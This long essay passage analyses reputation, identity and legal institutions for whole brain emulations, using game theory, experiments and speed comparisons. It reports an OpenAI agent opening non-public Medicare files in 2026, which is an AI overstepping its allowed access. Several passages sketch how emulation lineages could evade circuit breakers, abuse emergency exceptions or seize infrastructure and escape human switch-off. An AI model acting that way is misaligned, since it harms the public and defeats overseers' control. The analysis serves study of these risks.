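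Ordinary long-lived emulations might be easier to deter because they have more future to lose, as Salamon suggests. How much easier depends on their patience. Suppose an offender would lose one unit of income a year and values each year's income 5 percent less than the previous year's. Losing it for 40 years is then as bad as losing about 17 units today, and losing it forever is as bad as losing 20, so the threat of permanent exclusion would be only slightly stronger for an immortal emulation than for one with 40 years left. If the offender discounted the future by only 0.1 percent a year, the figures would be about 39 and 1,000, and the threat would be about 25 times as strong for the immortal emulation.

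Nagin's evidence that extra decades in prison add little deterrence suggests that many human offenders are closer to the impatient case. Faithful emulations of them would start out just as impatient. A selection board could look for patience as well as honesty, and patient emulations would have the most reason to fear losing their property, their right to make copies, or the reputation that brings them work.

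## Reputation among minds that can copy themselves and change names

A patient emulation has a lot to lose from a bad reputation, but only if people can connect its past conduct with its present name. Everyone in town knows the bookkeeper's face, but an emulation could change its face and voice in a moment, or send a copy to do business under a new name.

Economists study this problem with the prisoner's dilemma, in which two traders each decide whether to deal honestly or cheat. If both are honest, each earns 3 (the reward, R). If both cheat, each earns 1 (the punishment, P). If only one cheats, he earns 5 (the temptation, T) and his victim earns 0 (the sucker's payoff, S). In a single meeting, a trader earns more by cheating whatever the other does.

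In a repeated game, the same traders meet again, so a victim can respond to being cheated. The discount factor, d, is the weight between 0 and 1 that a trader gives to the next meeting relative to this one. It is low if the trader is impatient or if there may be no next meeting. Suppose nobody ever trusts a cheat again, so a cheat earns 1 at every later meeting. Honesty then brings 3 + 3d + 3d² and so on, which adds up to 3/(1 − d), while cheating brings 5 + d/(1 − d). Honesty is at least as good as cheating if d is at least (T − R)/(T − P), which here is 0.5. If d is 0.8, honesty brings 15 and cheating 9, but if d is 0.3, honesty brings 4.3 and cheating 5.4.

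### How people play

*On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* (Dal Bó and Fréchette, 2018) pooled data from 15 papers, with 2,415 participants in total. Experimenters can't control how patient people are, so they had a computer end each game at random. A d of 0.9 meant a 90 percent chance of another round. When a game ended, participants started a new one, usually with someone else.

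By their seventh game, 14 percent of participants began by cooperating if d was below the threshold, compared with 49 percent if it was above. Cooperation was therefore more common where the theory predicts it, but about half the participants still began by cheating when mutual honesty could have been worthwhile. One reason is that an honest player gets nothing if the other cheats. If a trader thinks his partner is equally likely to cheat always or to stay honest until cheated, d must be at least 0.6, instead of 0.5, for honesty to be worth the risk. Even in games that met this stricter kind of condition, only 56 percent began by cooperating.

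Experience made a large difference. For a game with a milder temptation than the one above, Dal Bó and Fréchette estimate that cooperation falls from 49 percent in people's first game to 20 percent by their fifteenth when there is only about a 10 percent chance of another round. With about a 90 percent chance, it rises from 62 to 81 percent. When another round was unlikely, people became much less cooperative within a single session, which is a warning about minds that might have centuries of brief encounters with strangers. This doesn't prove that the participants became dishonest, because the rules allowed them to defect and many were probably protecting themselves from others who did.

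In most of these experiments, very few players cooperated unconditionally. Most of the others always defected, copied their partner's last move, or cooperated until their partner defected and then defected from then on. Much of the good behaviour therefore depended on the partner being able to respond to bad behaviour.

### When partners keep changing

Most traders in a large economy rarely meet the same stranger twice, so victims rarely get the chance to punish whoever cheated them. Kandori's *Social Norms and Community Enforcement* (1992) shows that the community might punish cheaters instead, even if nobody knows anyone's name. Each person is honest until somebody cheats them, then cheats everyone they meet. Their victims do the same, so the cheating spreads until it reaches the person who started it. Fear of this collapse can keep people honest if the group is small enough.

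People don't seem to behave this way. In an experiment by John Duffy and Jack Ochs, which Dal Bó and Fréchette review, anonymous players in groups of 6 or 14 changed partners every round. Cooperation soon fell to about the level expected between strangers who meet once, even though d was 0.9. Gabriele Camera and Marco Casari got more cooperation in groups of four, but the payoffs in their experiment made cooperation attractive even in a single meeting.

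Camera and Casari also varied what the players knew. Showing them who had made each move helped more than showing them every move in the group without names. When names were shown and players met a new partner in the second round, 89 percent cooperated if the partner had been honest with someone else in the first round, and 62 percent if he had cheated. Among players who met the same partner again, the figures were 96 and 40 percent. People punish a partner for cheating someone else, but about half as strongly as when they were the victim.

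Kandori's other result is more useful for a large society. A community can sustain any mutually beneficial arrangement if each member carries a label, such as a reputation or a licence, and the community updates that label systematically. An emulation that can remove its label can escape this system.

### The value of a fresh name

Suppose a cheat has a probability e of getting a new name that people trust as much as the old one. Otherwise he keeps the bad name and earns 1 per meeting. After cheating, he can expect an average of eR + (1 − e)P at each later meeting, instead of P. Honesty now requires d to be at least

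(T − R) / (T − P − e(R − P)).

With no chance of escape, the threshold is the original 0.5. It rises to about 0.67 with an even chance of escape and about 0.91 with a 90 percent chance. If escape is certain, the threshold is 1, and cooperation fails because every trader gives the next meeting less weight than the current one. Cheating then gains a trader 2 and loses him nothing, however much he cares about the future.

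A charge for new names can fix this. If a newcomer has to pay F before anyone trusts him, a cheat who starts again under a new name gains T − R now and pays F at the next meeting, so F has to be at least (T − R)/d to deter cheating. That is about 2.2 when d is 0.9. d must also still be at least 0.5, or the trader would cheat and keep his bad name.

In *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, Friedman and Resnick (2001) study markets where new names are free and everyone can look up what each name has done. Their remedy for traders who cheat and then change names is to distrust newcomers. In their model, established traders cheat about half the newcomers they meet, and the newcomers put up with it until they have a record of their own. This discourages cheats from changing names, because they would have to go through it again.

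Distrusting newcomers is unpleasant, since most of them have done nothing wrong. A community could instead trust newcomers and threaten to stop all honest dealing if anybody ever cheated, but then one malicious member or one accidental mistake would end honest dealing for everyone. Friedman and Resnick prove that in a large population where people occasionally make mistakes, no stable arrangement does substantially better than distrusting newcomers.

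A community loses more when its members turn over faster. If a fraction a of them leaves in each round and newcomers replace them, the loss is about a/(2 − a) of what full honesty would have produced. That is 0.5 percent if members stay for 100 rounds on average, 5 percent if they stay for 10, and 11 percent if they stay for 5, so a society with many short-lived copies would lose the most.

*The value of reputation on eBay* (Resnick, Zeckhauser and colleagues, 2006) describes an experiment in which a dealer with a high reputation sold matched batches of vintage postcards on the auction site, some under his usual name and some under new ones. Buyers were willing to pay 8.1 percent more when he used his usual name. In an earlier version of the study, Resnick, Zeckhauser and colleagues (2003) also reported that one or two negative ratings on a new name did not lower its prices, perhaps because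 buyers already trusted new names so little.

The experiment covers one dealer and one kind of cheap goods, but it fits the theory that a good name is worth keeping and a bad one is easy to replace. It also shows how weak a restraint reputation can be. A dealer with sales of $10,000 a year would lose about $810 a year until buyers trusted his new name as much as his old one. That loss would not stop him from keeping $5,000 for goods he never sent, unless the law could also reach him.

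### Many names with one owner

A cheat can also use several names at once, which is known in computer security as a Sybil attack. In *The Sybil Attack*, Douceur asks how a computer network could make sure that a thousand members are a thousand separate parties. Without an authority that vouches for them, the network could give each applicant a task that takes a lot of computing power. But anyone with a thousand times the minimum computing power can pass as a thousand members. The network also has to test everyone at the same time, or one applicant can take the test repeatedly under different names.

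Recommendations don't solve the problem. If a market admits anyone recommended by five members, a party that controls five names can admit as many more as it likes. Douceur concludes that attacks using multiple identities are always possible without a central authority, except under unrealistic conditions, such as all parties having nearly equal resources.

Emulations make those conditions even less realistic. If the test were an hour of written work, an emulation running at 1,000 times human speed could finish it in less than four seconds and complete a thousand in an hour. A rich lineage could pass even a perfect test for separate minds, because its copies are separate minds. A customer who checks three references from an engineer's former clients may have talked to three real people, all copied from the engineer. The customer needs to know that the references are independent, which counting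 minds can't establish.

### Who keeps the good name after a fork

Suppose an architect who has designed sound buildings for twenty years splits into two copies. Both remember the work and have the skill, so the record is equally good evidence of each one's ability, and each can fairly claim it.

But a reputation also keeps its owner honest because she can lose it. If each copy inherits the full record and from then on is judged only on her own conduct, the architect can fork before every fraud, and only the copy that cheats will lose her good name. That amounts to an e of 1, since the copies can produce a new trusted name whenever they want by forking again.

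The law could let only one copy keep the name and make the other start as a newcomer. This removes the loophole but burdens honest copies, especially short-lived ones. An honest copy with a 90 percent chance of another job after each one would earn 30 on average and pay an entry cost of about 2.2. With a 50 percent chance, it would earn only 6, and the entry cost would have to be 4.

A copy made for a single job has a d of 0. Giving it ten jobs and a fixed deletion date might not help much. It has no reason to be honest on the last job, so it has no reputation to protect on the ninth, and so on back to the first. People don't reason quite this strictly, but their cooperation does tend to collapse as a known end approaches. Dal Bó's *Cooperation under the Shadow of the Future* found that people cooperated more when any round might be followed by another than when the game had a fixed end,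 even when the expected length was the same.

A copy with an hour to live has little use for stolen money, though, so if it stole, it would usually be to benefit its lineage. Customers would therefore want to know whose copy it was.

### A long life

As with punishment, a longer life makes reputation a stronger restraint, but only slightly if the emulation is impatient. Suppose a trader makes one deal a year with the same partner, values each year 5 percent less than the one before, and has a 2 percent chance of dying each year. His d is 0.95 × 0.98, or about 0.93, and would be 0.95 without the risk of death. With the payoffs above, he stays honest as long as e is no more than 2 − 1/d, so removing the risk of death raises the highest chance of escape at which he stays honest from about 93 to 95 percent. A more patient trader with a d of 0.99 would stay honest even if the chance of escape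 were about 99 percent.

Speed can work in the opposite direction. At 1,000 times human speed, an emulation that deals with a biological customer once a week waits 19 years of its own time between meetings. If it discounts each of those years by 5 percent, its d is only 0.37, which is below the threshold of 0.5 even if escape is impossible. Two equally fast emulations with the same discount rate that meet every day of their own time would have a d of more than 0.999. An impatient emulation could therefore be honest with equally fast emulations and cheat biological people, even if it thought no less of them. An emulation that discounted its years by only 0.1 percent would have a d of 0.98 with the weekly customer.

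Biological customers could better protect themselves by dealing through a fast agent who meets the emulation more often, or by sharing their records so that every customer responds when the emulation cheats one of them. Both remedies work only if the emulation keeps the same name between meetings.

### The lineage as a brand

Copying may also make reputation stronger. If a copy cheats you, you learn a good deal about every other copy with the same character, while being cheated by a stranger teaches you little about the next stranger. Suppose customers think 5 percent of lineages (groups of copies made from the same person) are crooked, that copies from crooked lineages cheat on half their jobs, and that copies from honest ones are wrongly accused of cheating on 1 percent of theirs. After a single accusation, a customer should think the whole lineage is crooked with a probability of about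 72 percent. These figures are invented, but a lineage that lived by selling its work would have a lot to fear from one bad copy.

That gives it a reason to behave like a company protecting a brand. Suppose a lineage has N copies, each with its own customers, and everyone stops trusting all of them if one cheats. The cheating copy gains T − R, or 2, once, but each of the N copies loses R − P, also 2, at every later meeting. The lineage does better by staying honest if d is at least 1/(N + 1), which is the familiar 0.5 with one copy and 0.01 with 99. A selfish copy might ignore its relatives' losses, but they would have a strong reason to watch it. This penalty would come from customers alone and doesn't include any fines a court might impose on the lineage.

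This restraint applies to a single theft. If all 99 copies cheated on the same day, the lineage would gain 99 times as much and lose no more than before, so the threshold would return to 0.5. If the victims lost so much that they could no longer refuse to deal with the lineage, no discount factor would be high enough to deter the theft. A shared reputation therefore protects strongly against a dishonest contractor, but only weakly against a lineage that runs the banks, the police and the power stations and plans to seize them all at once.

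A brand is also easy to sabotage. A rival who stole one saved state could trick it into cheating and ruin the reputation of a million innocent copies. Customers might respond by forgiving the first offence. In laboratory games, players who can't be sure what their partner did are much more likely to overlook one or two signs of cheating before they retaliate. Forgiveness would protect innocent lineages, but it would also let a dishonest lineage cheat occasionally and blame thieves.

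One copy's conduct is weaker evidence about another if the two separated long ago. Customers would therefore have to know when the copies separated as well as which lineage they came from.

### Certified names

Reputation can't hold a lineage accountable if the lineage can hide which copies belong to it. Ford and Strauss (2008) argue that online accountability usually fails because names are disposable, not because they are anonymous. Moore (2018) points out that a durable identity need not be a real name, as long as it persists within a particular setting. Certification could therefore make people answerable without exposing everything about them.

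Friedman and Resnick propose letting each person obtain only one name for a given market. They compare the method to an envelope lined with carbon paper. The applicant writes a new name on a sheet, seals it inside, and signs the outside with her real name. The issuer checks that she has not applied before and signs the envelope, and the carbon paper copies the issuer's signature onto the sheet. She can now prove that the issuer certified her new name, but the issuer never sees that name. Cryptography can do the same with numbers.

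Steven Adler, Zoë Hitzig, Shrey Jain and colleagues developed a similar idea for an internet full of AI in *Personhood Credentials* (2024). An issuer would give each person at most one credential, which would show websites that the holder was a person without revealing which one. The scheme relies partly on AI being unable to pass for a human in an office. Ford and Strauss likewise wanted to issue names at parties, since nobody can attend two at the same time. Copies of an emulation could attend twenty at once in rented robots, each with a real human mind.

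An issuer would therefore have to decide whether to give a credential to each copy or to each scanned person. If every copy got one, a lineage could obtain as many credentials as it had computers to run copies on. If each scanned person got one, all of that person's copies would have to share it, even if there were a million, and a ban on one copy would shut out the rest.

Holders can also sell their credentials. In 2024, Puja Ohlhaver and two colleagues described how this happened on Idena, a network that gave each person one account and made everyone solve puzzles at the same hour, much as Douceur's analysis recommends. Operators paid people to pass the test and hand over control of their accounts, and a few operators ended up with a large share of the accounts. Emulations whose wages barely covered their rent would be tempted to sell in the same way.

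A different proposal suits short-lived copies better. Tobin South and colleagues suggested in 2025 that an AI agent should carry signed proof of whom it works for and what it may do. A copy made for an hour's work could carry such proof from its lineage, so the customer would rely on the lineage's record and the copy would not have to build its own.

The remedies need different things, and each would fail some people.

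| Remedy | What it needs | Who must run it | Where it goes wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distrust of newcomers | A public record of what each name has done | Whoever keeps the record | Honest newcomers suffer, above all short-lived copies |
| Entry fee | A price that outweighs the gain from one theft | The owner of the market | Poor emulations can't enter, and a rich lineage hardly notices |
| Deposit that a cheat forfeits | A reliable judgment of who cheated | A court or arbitrator | The poor can't afford it, and judges make mistakes |
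| One name for each mind | Proof that an applicant has no other name | A single issuer, or several that share their lists | A lineage can create more minds, or buy names from others |
| One mark for each lineage | A record of every scan and every fork | Whoever controls the data centres and copying services | Hidden computers escape it, and innocent relatives share the blame |

Reputation in the bookkeeper's town needs no office to run it, and Ellickson's ranchers managed theirs with gossip. Among emulations, anyone who wanted a better safeguard than wasteful distrust of newcomers would probably have to rely on an issuer of names. A corrupt issuer could ruin opponents by cancelling their names or help friends by giving them clean ones. Friedman and Resnick suggest auctioning the job under a contract with regular audits. That might be enough for an auction site, but it would be a weak check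 on an office that certified every mind in a country.

Competition between issuers would limit that power, but it would also let each emulation get more names. If ten issuers kept their lists secret from one another, an emulation could collect ten clean names and ruin nine of them by cheating before it had any reason to be honest.

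## Human-speed courts, legislatures and elections facing fast minds

An office that cancels a cheat's name must act before the cheat has finished using that name. At 1,000 times human speed, an emulation would have about a week to prepare while an official took ten minutes to decide. An emulated president running at that speed would experience a four-year term as 4,000 years.

| Human step | Calendar time | Experienced at 5 times human speed | Experienced at 1,000 times |
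|---|---|---|---|
| An urgent decision | 10 minutes | 50 minutes | 1 week |
| An overnight court order | 12 hours | 2.5 days | 1.4 years |
| A trial | 1 year | 5 years | 1,000 years |
| A term of office | 4 years | 20 years | 4,000 years |

*Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* estimates that early emulations could run at up to about five times human speed, and ordinary courts could cope with that. In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Shulman and Bostrom (2020) think that digital minds could probably run at least thousands of times faster than ours, given enough hardware.

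Fast thinking doesn't make concrete set sooner or trucks drive faster. An emulation that wanted an army of robots would still have to wait for factories to build them. A slow legal response is most dangerous when the whole offence takes place inside computers, as with the theft of computing time or of an emulation's saved state.

### What delay does to courts and legislatures

If an emulated witness ran 1,000 times faster than a human, a court that took a year to open a trial would be asking her about something that happened 1,000 years earlier in her own life. Logs and archived copies could replace her memory, but if a defendant running at the same speed knew that a judge was considering a search, a ten-minute decision would give him a week to delete them, and he probably would. If the judge took one night to freeze his assets, he would have more than a year of his own time to move them.

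A late punishment also deters an impatient offender less. Suppose again that a theft gains 10 and carries a 20 percent chance of a punishment worth 100, for an expected penalty of 20. If the thief values each year 5 percent less than the one before, and the punishment comes after t years of his experience, the expected penalty is 20 × 0.95ᵗ. This falls below the gain of 10 after about thirteen and a half years. A court could easily punish a biological thief within that time, but it would have about five days to punish an emulation running at 1,000 times human speed. If the emulation discounted each year by only 0.1 percent, the court would have about eight months.

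Legislatures don't need to be as fast as courts, because many laws are general and stay useful for a long time. A ban on theft, for example, doesn't need to be passed again every year. Delay matters more when a law deals with a new practice, since the practice may have changed by the time the law passes. An emulated tax lawyer could also spend 4,000 hours, about two years' work for a human lawyer, looking for a loophole during the afternoon after the vote.

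Bostrom and Shulman share Caplan's worry about expropriation in a faster society, and extend it to wars and revolutions. If a country averaged one revolution every 200 years, a society 1,000 times faster would have one about every ten weeks, or 400 in an eighty-year human life. Some causes of revolution, such as failed harvests, would not speed up, so the real number might be much lower, but even a small fraction of 400 would be too many.

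### When one voter can become a billion

Copying breaks elections even if every emulation thinks at human speed. If one emulated voter and all her copies each made a new copy every month, they would become just over a billion voters in thirty months, which is less than a single presidential term.

The extra copies would need to exist only on polling day. If the computer running each copy rents for $1 an hour, 100,000 additional voters would cost $2.4 million for 24 hours. A rule that voters must have existed for a year would raise the cost to about $877 million. But copies that earned their rent would cost their lineage nothing, so the rule would stop only those that could not find enough paid work.

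Bostrom and Shulman conclude that once people can mass-produce minds that reliably support a cause, a democracy must either change the rule of one person, one vote or regulate the creation of such minds. The case for giving every copy a vote is that each one lives under the law and can suffer from it. They defend the principle that two beings with the same abilities and conscious experience have the same moral status, however they came to exist. But they also recognise that if copies could vote, ordinary democratic principles would let an enormous digital majority control welfare payments and the property system. If every copy could claim an equal basic income, the payment would have to fall below what a biological person can live on.

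In *3. Uploading*, Dearnaley proposes one vote for each person originally scanned, shared among the copies and the original if she survives the scan. A living woman with 999 copies would have a thousandth of a vote. Dearnaley applies the same rule to human rights and moral worth, which is much harder to accept because a country can't sensibly divide a right not to be tortured.

Shulman and Bostrom suggest judging such rules by asking whether we would accept them for humans with the same powers. If people could make a baby every few minutes by pouring garden waste into a machine, governments would probably limit how many they made. Parents might have to put up enough money to support each child, or get one of a fixed number of permits. Similarly, if people could copy themselves, a constitution might require them to share their voting power with their copies.

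Suppose a country has 50 million biological voters and a billion emulations, a million copies of each of 1,000 scanned people. The table compares four voting rules. The third, an invented compromise, gives each lineage votes in proportion to the square root of its size.

| Rule | Emulations' share of all votes | What a lineage gains by doubling |
|---|---|---|
| One vote per copy | 95 percent | Twice as many votes |
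| One vote per scanned person | 0.002 percent | Nothing |
| Square root of the number of copies | 2 percent | 41 percent more votes |
| Permits for 100 voting copies per scanned person | 0.2 percent | Nothing |

No voting rule can both give every copy's vote equal weight and remove the incentive to make more copies. How much this matters depends on what elections are for. If they pool voters' judgement about which candidate is competent, a million recent copies of one person add little information beyond the first, because they will mostly think alike. But if voting protects people from bad rulers, each copy needs that protection as much as its original does.

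In an exchange with a reader, Dearnaley argues that a technologically advanced society has to be egalitarian, because even a few disaffected people with the right skills could do massive damage. That is a reason to worry about his own rule, which would give a billion skilled emulations almost no say in the example country. The reader wondered whether the argument applies to emulations, since someone could switch off the troublemakers or copy them less often. That would be brutal, and it would only work while somebody else controlled the emulations' computers.

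His rule also lets people who are scanned at death keep voting. If everyone were scanned, in a stable population with a life expectancy of eighty years, the dead would have as many votes as the living after about eighty years.

Constitutional limits on what the majority can take might protect biological people better than any way of counting votes. Shulman and Bostrom argue that digital minds could make the world so rich that humans might do extremely well with 0.01 percent of its resources, which would leave everyone else almost as well off. To make such a guarantee last, they suggest creating a large majority of digital minds who want to uphold it. For emulations, that would mean choosing donors who already support the guarantee and copying them in large numbers. This is uncomfortably close to rigging elections in advance, and Shulman and Bostrom themselves ask whether it is wrong to engineer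 a population's consent.

Differences in speed also make elections hard to schedule. If emulations running at 1,000 times human speed wanted an election every four years of their own time, they would vote every 35 hours. Biological citizens could hardly follow the campaigns. If elections kept to the human schedule, however, an emulation would wait 4,000 years of its own time between chances to vote out a bad government.

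### Circuit breakers in automated trading

Stock exchanges already deal with software that acts faster than any official can. In the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010, American share prices fell by more than 5 percent within minutes and recovered most of the loss soon afterwards. An automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange stopped trading in a major stock-index future for five seconds. Its price steadied when trading resumed and soon began to rise. Regulators took almost five months to publish their main report on the crash. American prosecutors charged a trader in London with contributing to it in 2015, and a judge sentenced him in 2020.

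A circuit breaker is a safeguard that halts trading when prices move too far. American exchanges now stop all trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 share index falls 7 percent in a day, and again if it falls 13 percent. If it falls 20 percent, they close for the day. They used the 15-minute halt four times in March 2020.

People write these rules slowly, in advance, and machines apply them immediately. The exchange can enforce them because every order has to pass through it. A data centre could similarly enforce automatic limits on how fast a lineage of emulations could copy itself or transfer money. But a 15-minute halt, which gives human traders time to think, would give an emulation running at 1,000 times human speed the equivalent of more than ten days to plan its next move. The five-second pause in Chicago was far too short for people to deliberate, but it may have helped by giving other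 traders, many of them also using software, a chance to place buy orders.

A circuit breaker can also make matters worse. In January 2016, China introduced one that halted trading after a 5 percent fall and closed the market after 7 percent. It closed the market twice in four days before regulators suspended it. Many observers thought traders had rushed to sell before the halt trapped them. Similarly, if a rule froze a lineage's growth once it owned 10 percent of a country's computers, the lineage might stop at 9 percent, prepare quietly, and then seize most of the rest in one move.

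A circuit breaker also has to measure the right thing. In 2012 faulty software cost the trading firm Knight Capital more than $460 million in about 45 minutes. The losses grew while its staff looked for the fault, and one of their attempted fixes made the problem worse.

### The Medicare breach of 2026

In June 2026 an AI agent belonging to OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, opened non-public files in an Australian government portal that holds statistics from Medicare, the national health insurance system. The dates of the case show how long human institutions can take to respond to software, though the case shows nothing about human motives because the agent was not an emulation of a person.

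The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026) reports that the breach took place on 18 June, and that OpenAI learned of it in August and told the government on 10 September. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) adds some of the steps, based on documents the government released to parliament.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Days since the breach | The same time at 1,000 times human speed |
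|---|---|---|---|
| 12 August | OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by this date | 55 | 151 years |
| 10 September | OpenAI emailed the agency that runs Medicare | 84 | 230 years |
| 19 September | The news reached the prime minister's office | 93 | 255 years |
| 24 September | The prime minister told the public | 98 | 268 years |
| 6 October | OpenAI appeared at a parliamentary hearing | 110 | 301 years |

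The agency took almost 36 hours to notice the email, because OpenAI had sent it to an inbox for tips from the public. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained that the company had taken "way too long" to notify the government, SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026) reports. In November he said his government would set up a regulator and make AI companies report such incidents. It planned to introduce the legislation in 2027, according to The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*.

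Most of the delay came before any court or legislature was involved. OpenAI took up to 55 days to record the breach, then knew about it for at least 29 more before telling the government. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, told the hearing that the company had wanted to understand more of the facts first. He also agreed that the breach might never have become known without OpenAI's email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*.

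OpenAI then began to monitor its models in real time during training. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reports that this allowed the company to tell the state of New South Wales about another breach within 48 hours. Better monitoring and a willingness to report incomplete information cut the delay from 84 days to two, although the officials who received the reports were no faster. Even two days would be five and a half years for an emulation running at 1,000 times human speed. The improvement also depended on the company reporting its own software, and a lineage that committed a crime on purpose would not want to help in this way.

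### Speed limits

A law could stop emulations from running much faster than people. Faster emulations need more hardware, so inspectors could look for violations in large data centres. Shulman and Bostrom cite Hanson's estimate that doubling an emulation's speed would require roughly twice as much hardware, up to speeds well above a human's. A mind at 1,000 times human speed would therefore need about as much hardware as 1,000 minds at human speed.

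A lineage could respond to the speed limit by running those 1,000 slower copies instead, but they would be a poor substitute for one fast mind on some tasks. Suppose a tenth of the work on a plan must be done in sequence, because each step depends on the last, and the copies can share the rest equally. A thousand copies would finish the plan about ten times as fast as one person, while a single fast mind would finish it 1,000 times as fast. If only a hundredth had to be done in sequence, the copies would finish about 91 times as fast. A speed limit would therefore work best against plans that are hard to divide, and it would need to be combined with a limit on copying.

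A country that banned fast engineers might also fall behind one that allowed them, and emulations would have a serious complaint of their own. Shulman and Bostrom think the benefit of a longer life should be measured in experienced time. In ten calendar years, an emulation limited to five times human speed would experience fifty years, instead of 10,000 at a thousand times human speed. An emulation with no natural lifespan might get those years later, but one that expected its owner to delete it would lose them for good.

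A narrower law could limit the speed only of emulations in charge of weapons, banks or government departments, leaving emulated scientists free to think quickly. However, a slow minister could still take orders from a fast adviser, so the law would also have to restrict whom officials consulted.

### Waiting periods before irreversible acts

A waiting period delays an emulation's actions without slowing its thinking. A government might require thirty days' notice before anyone deleted a lineage's last backup, sold most of a country's computers or changed the constitution. People could object during that time, and a court could stop the act before it became irreversible.

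Waiting periods can give people time to calm down or give the public time to respond. Several American states make gun buyers wait a few days to collect their guns, and Michael Luca and colleagues estimated in a 2017 study that such laws reduced gun homicides by about 17 percent, probably in part because angry buyers calm down. An emulation running at 1,000 times human speed would experience three days in a little over four minutes, so a law meant to prevent impulsive acts should count the emulation's own time. If the wait is meant to let the public respond, the law has to use calendar time, and a thirty-day wait would then last 82 years for the emulation.

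It could spend those 82 years preparing for every likely objection. It might also avoid the rule by splitting a large transfer into thousands of small ones, each reversible alone but impossible to reverse in practice once they had all gone through. Some irreversible acts can't wait, such as cutting off a network that an intruder is about to take over, so the law would need an exception for emergencies. Any lineage planning a coup would claim that this exception covered its actions.

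### Fast courts and who watches them

Emulated judges at 1,000 times human speed could finish a one-year trial in less than nine hours. Hanson's case for law depends on courts of roughly this kind, and emulated police could work just as fast. But these courts would exist to restrain emulations that people can't fully trust, and the judges would be emulations too. If emulations behave well only under constraint, the judges need constraints as well. A human appeal court that took a year to hear a complaint would leave a corrupt judge in place for 1,000 years of her own time.

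Dearnaley's aligned AI would break this circle only if someone had already built one that people could trust with more power than any emulation.

The best reply is that human institutions are circular in the same way. A police officer refuses bribes partly because another officer might arrest him, and that officer fears prosecutors, who fear journalists and voters. All of these people share the faults they guard against in the others. James Madison defended the American constitution's separation of powers on this basis in 1788, arguing that officials' ambitions should counteract one another. Rival emulations running at the same speed could likewise check one another, provided that an emulated judge who exposed a corrupt colleague could expect others to support her.

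This requires the judges to be real rivals. Suppose each has a 10 percent chance of being corrupt, and a verdict needs five of nine votes. If the nine come from unrelated lineages and their faults are independent, the chance of a corrupt majority is about 0.09 percent. If they are recent copies of one judge, the chance is close to 10 percent. The rivals must also be roughly equal. A court whose judges ran at ten times human speed could not restrain a lineage running at 1,000 times human speed, even if every judge were honest.

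Rival emulations have less reason to protect biological people. Two lineages may watch each other closely for theft and still agree to take human property, much as Hart's slave-owners dealt scrupulously with one another. Biological people would need judges or advocates in the fast courts who depended on them for their positions. An emulated advocate might start out strongly loyal to her biological clients but lose that loyalty over centuries of work among fast colleagues. Her clients could replace her each month with a fresh copy from her saved state, but at 1,000 times human speed each copy would still experience about 82 years.

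Biological people could also check a fast court by examining a random sample of its decisions. If 1 percent of its verdicts were corrupt, a sample of 300 would have a 95 percent chance of including at least one. But the reviewers would have to recognise a corrupt verdict, which could be difficult if the court had developed several centuries' worth of new law since the last review.

They would then need a way to act on what they found. From 1689, the English Parliament authorised military discipline for only a limited period, usually a year, so the king had to keep returning to Parliament to keep a lawful standing army. Similarly, a fast court's right to use its computers could expire every day unless a human committee renewed it. If the committee was slow, the judges would stop running until it decided, so the delay would hurt the emulations more than the humans. One day would still give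 the judges 2.7 subjective years to do harm, and the arrangement would work only if humans could switch off the computers. Once the court, or a lineage allied with it, had its own power station and guards, the judges could ignore the committee.
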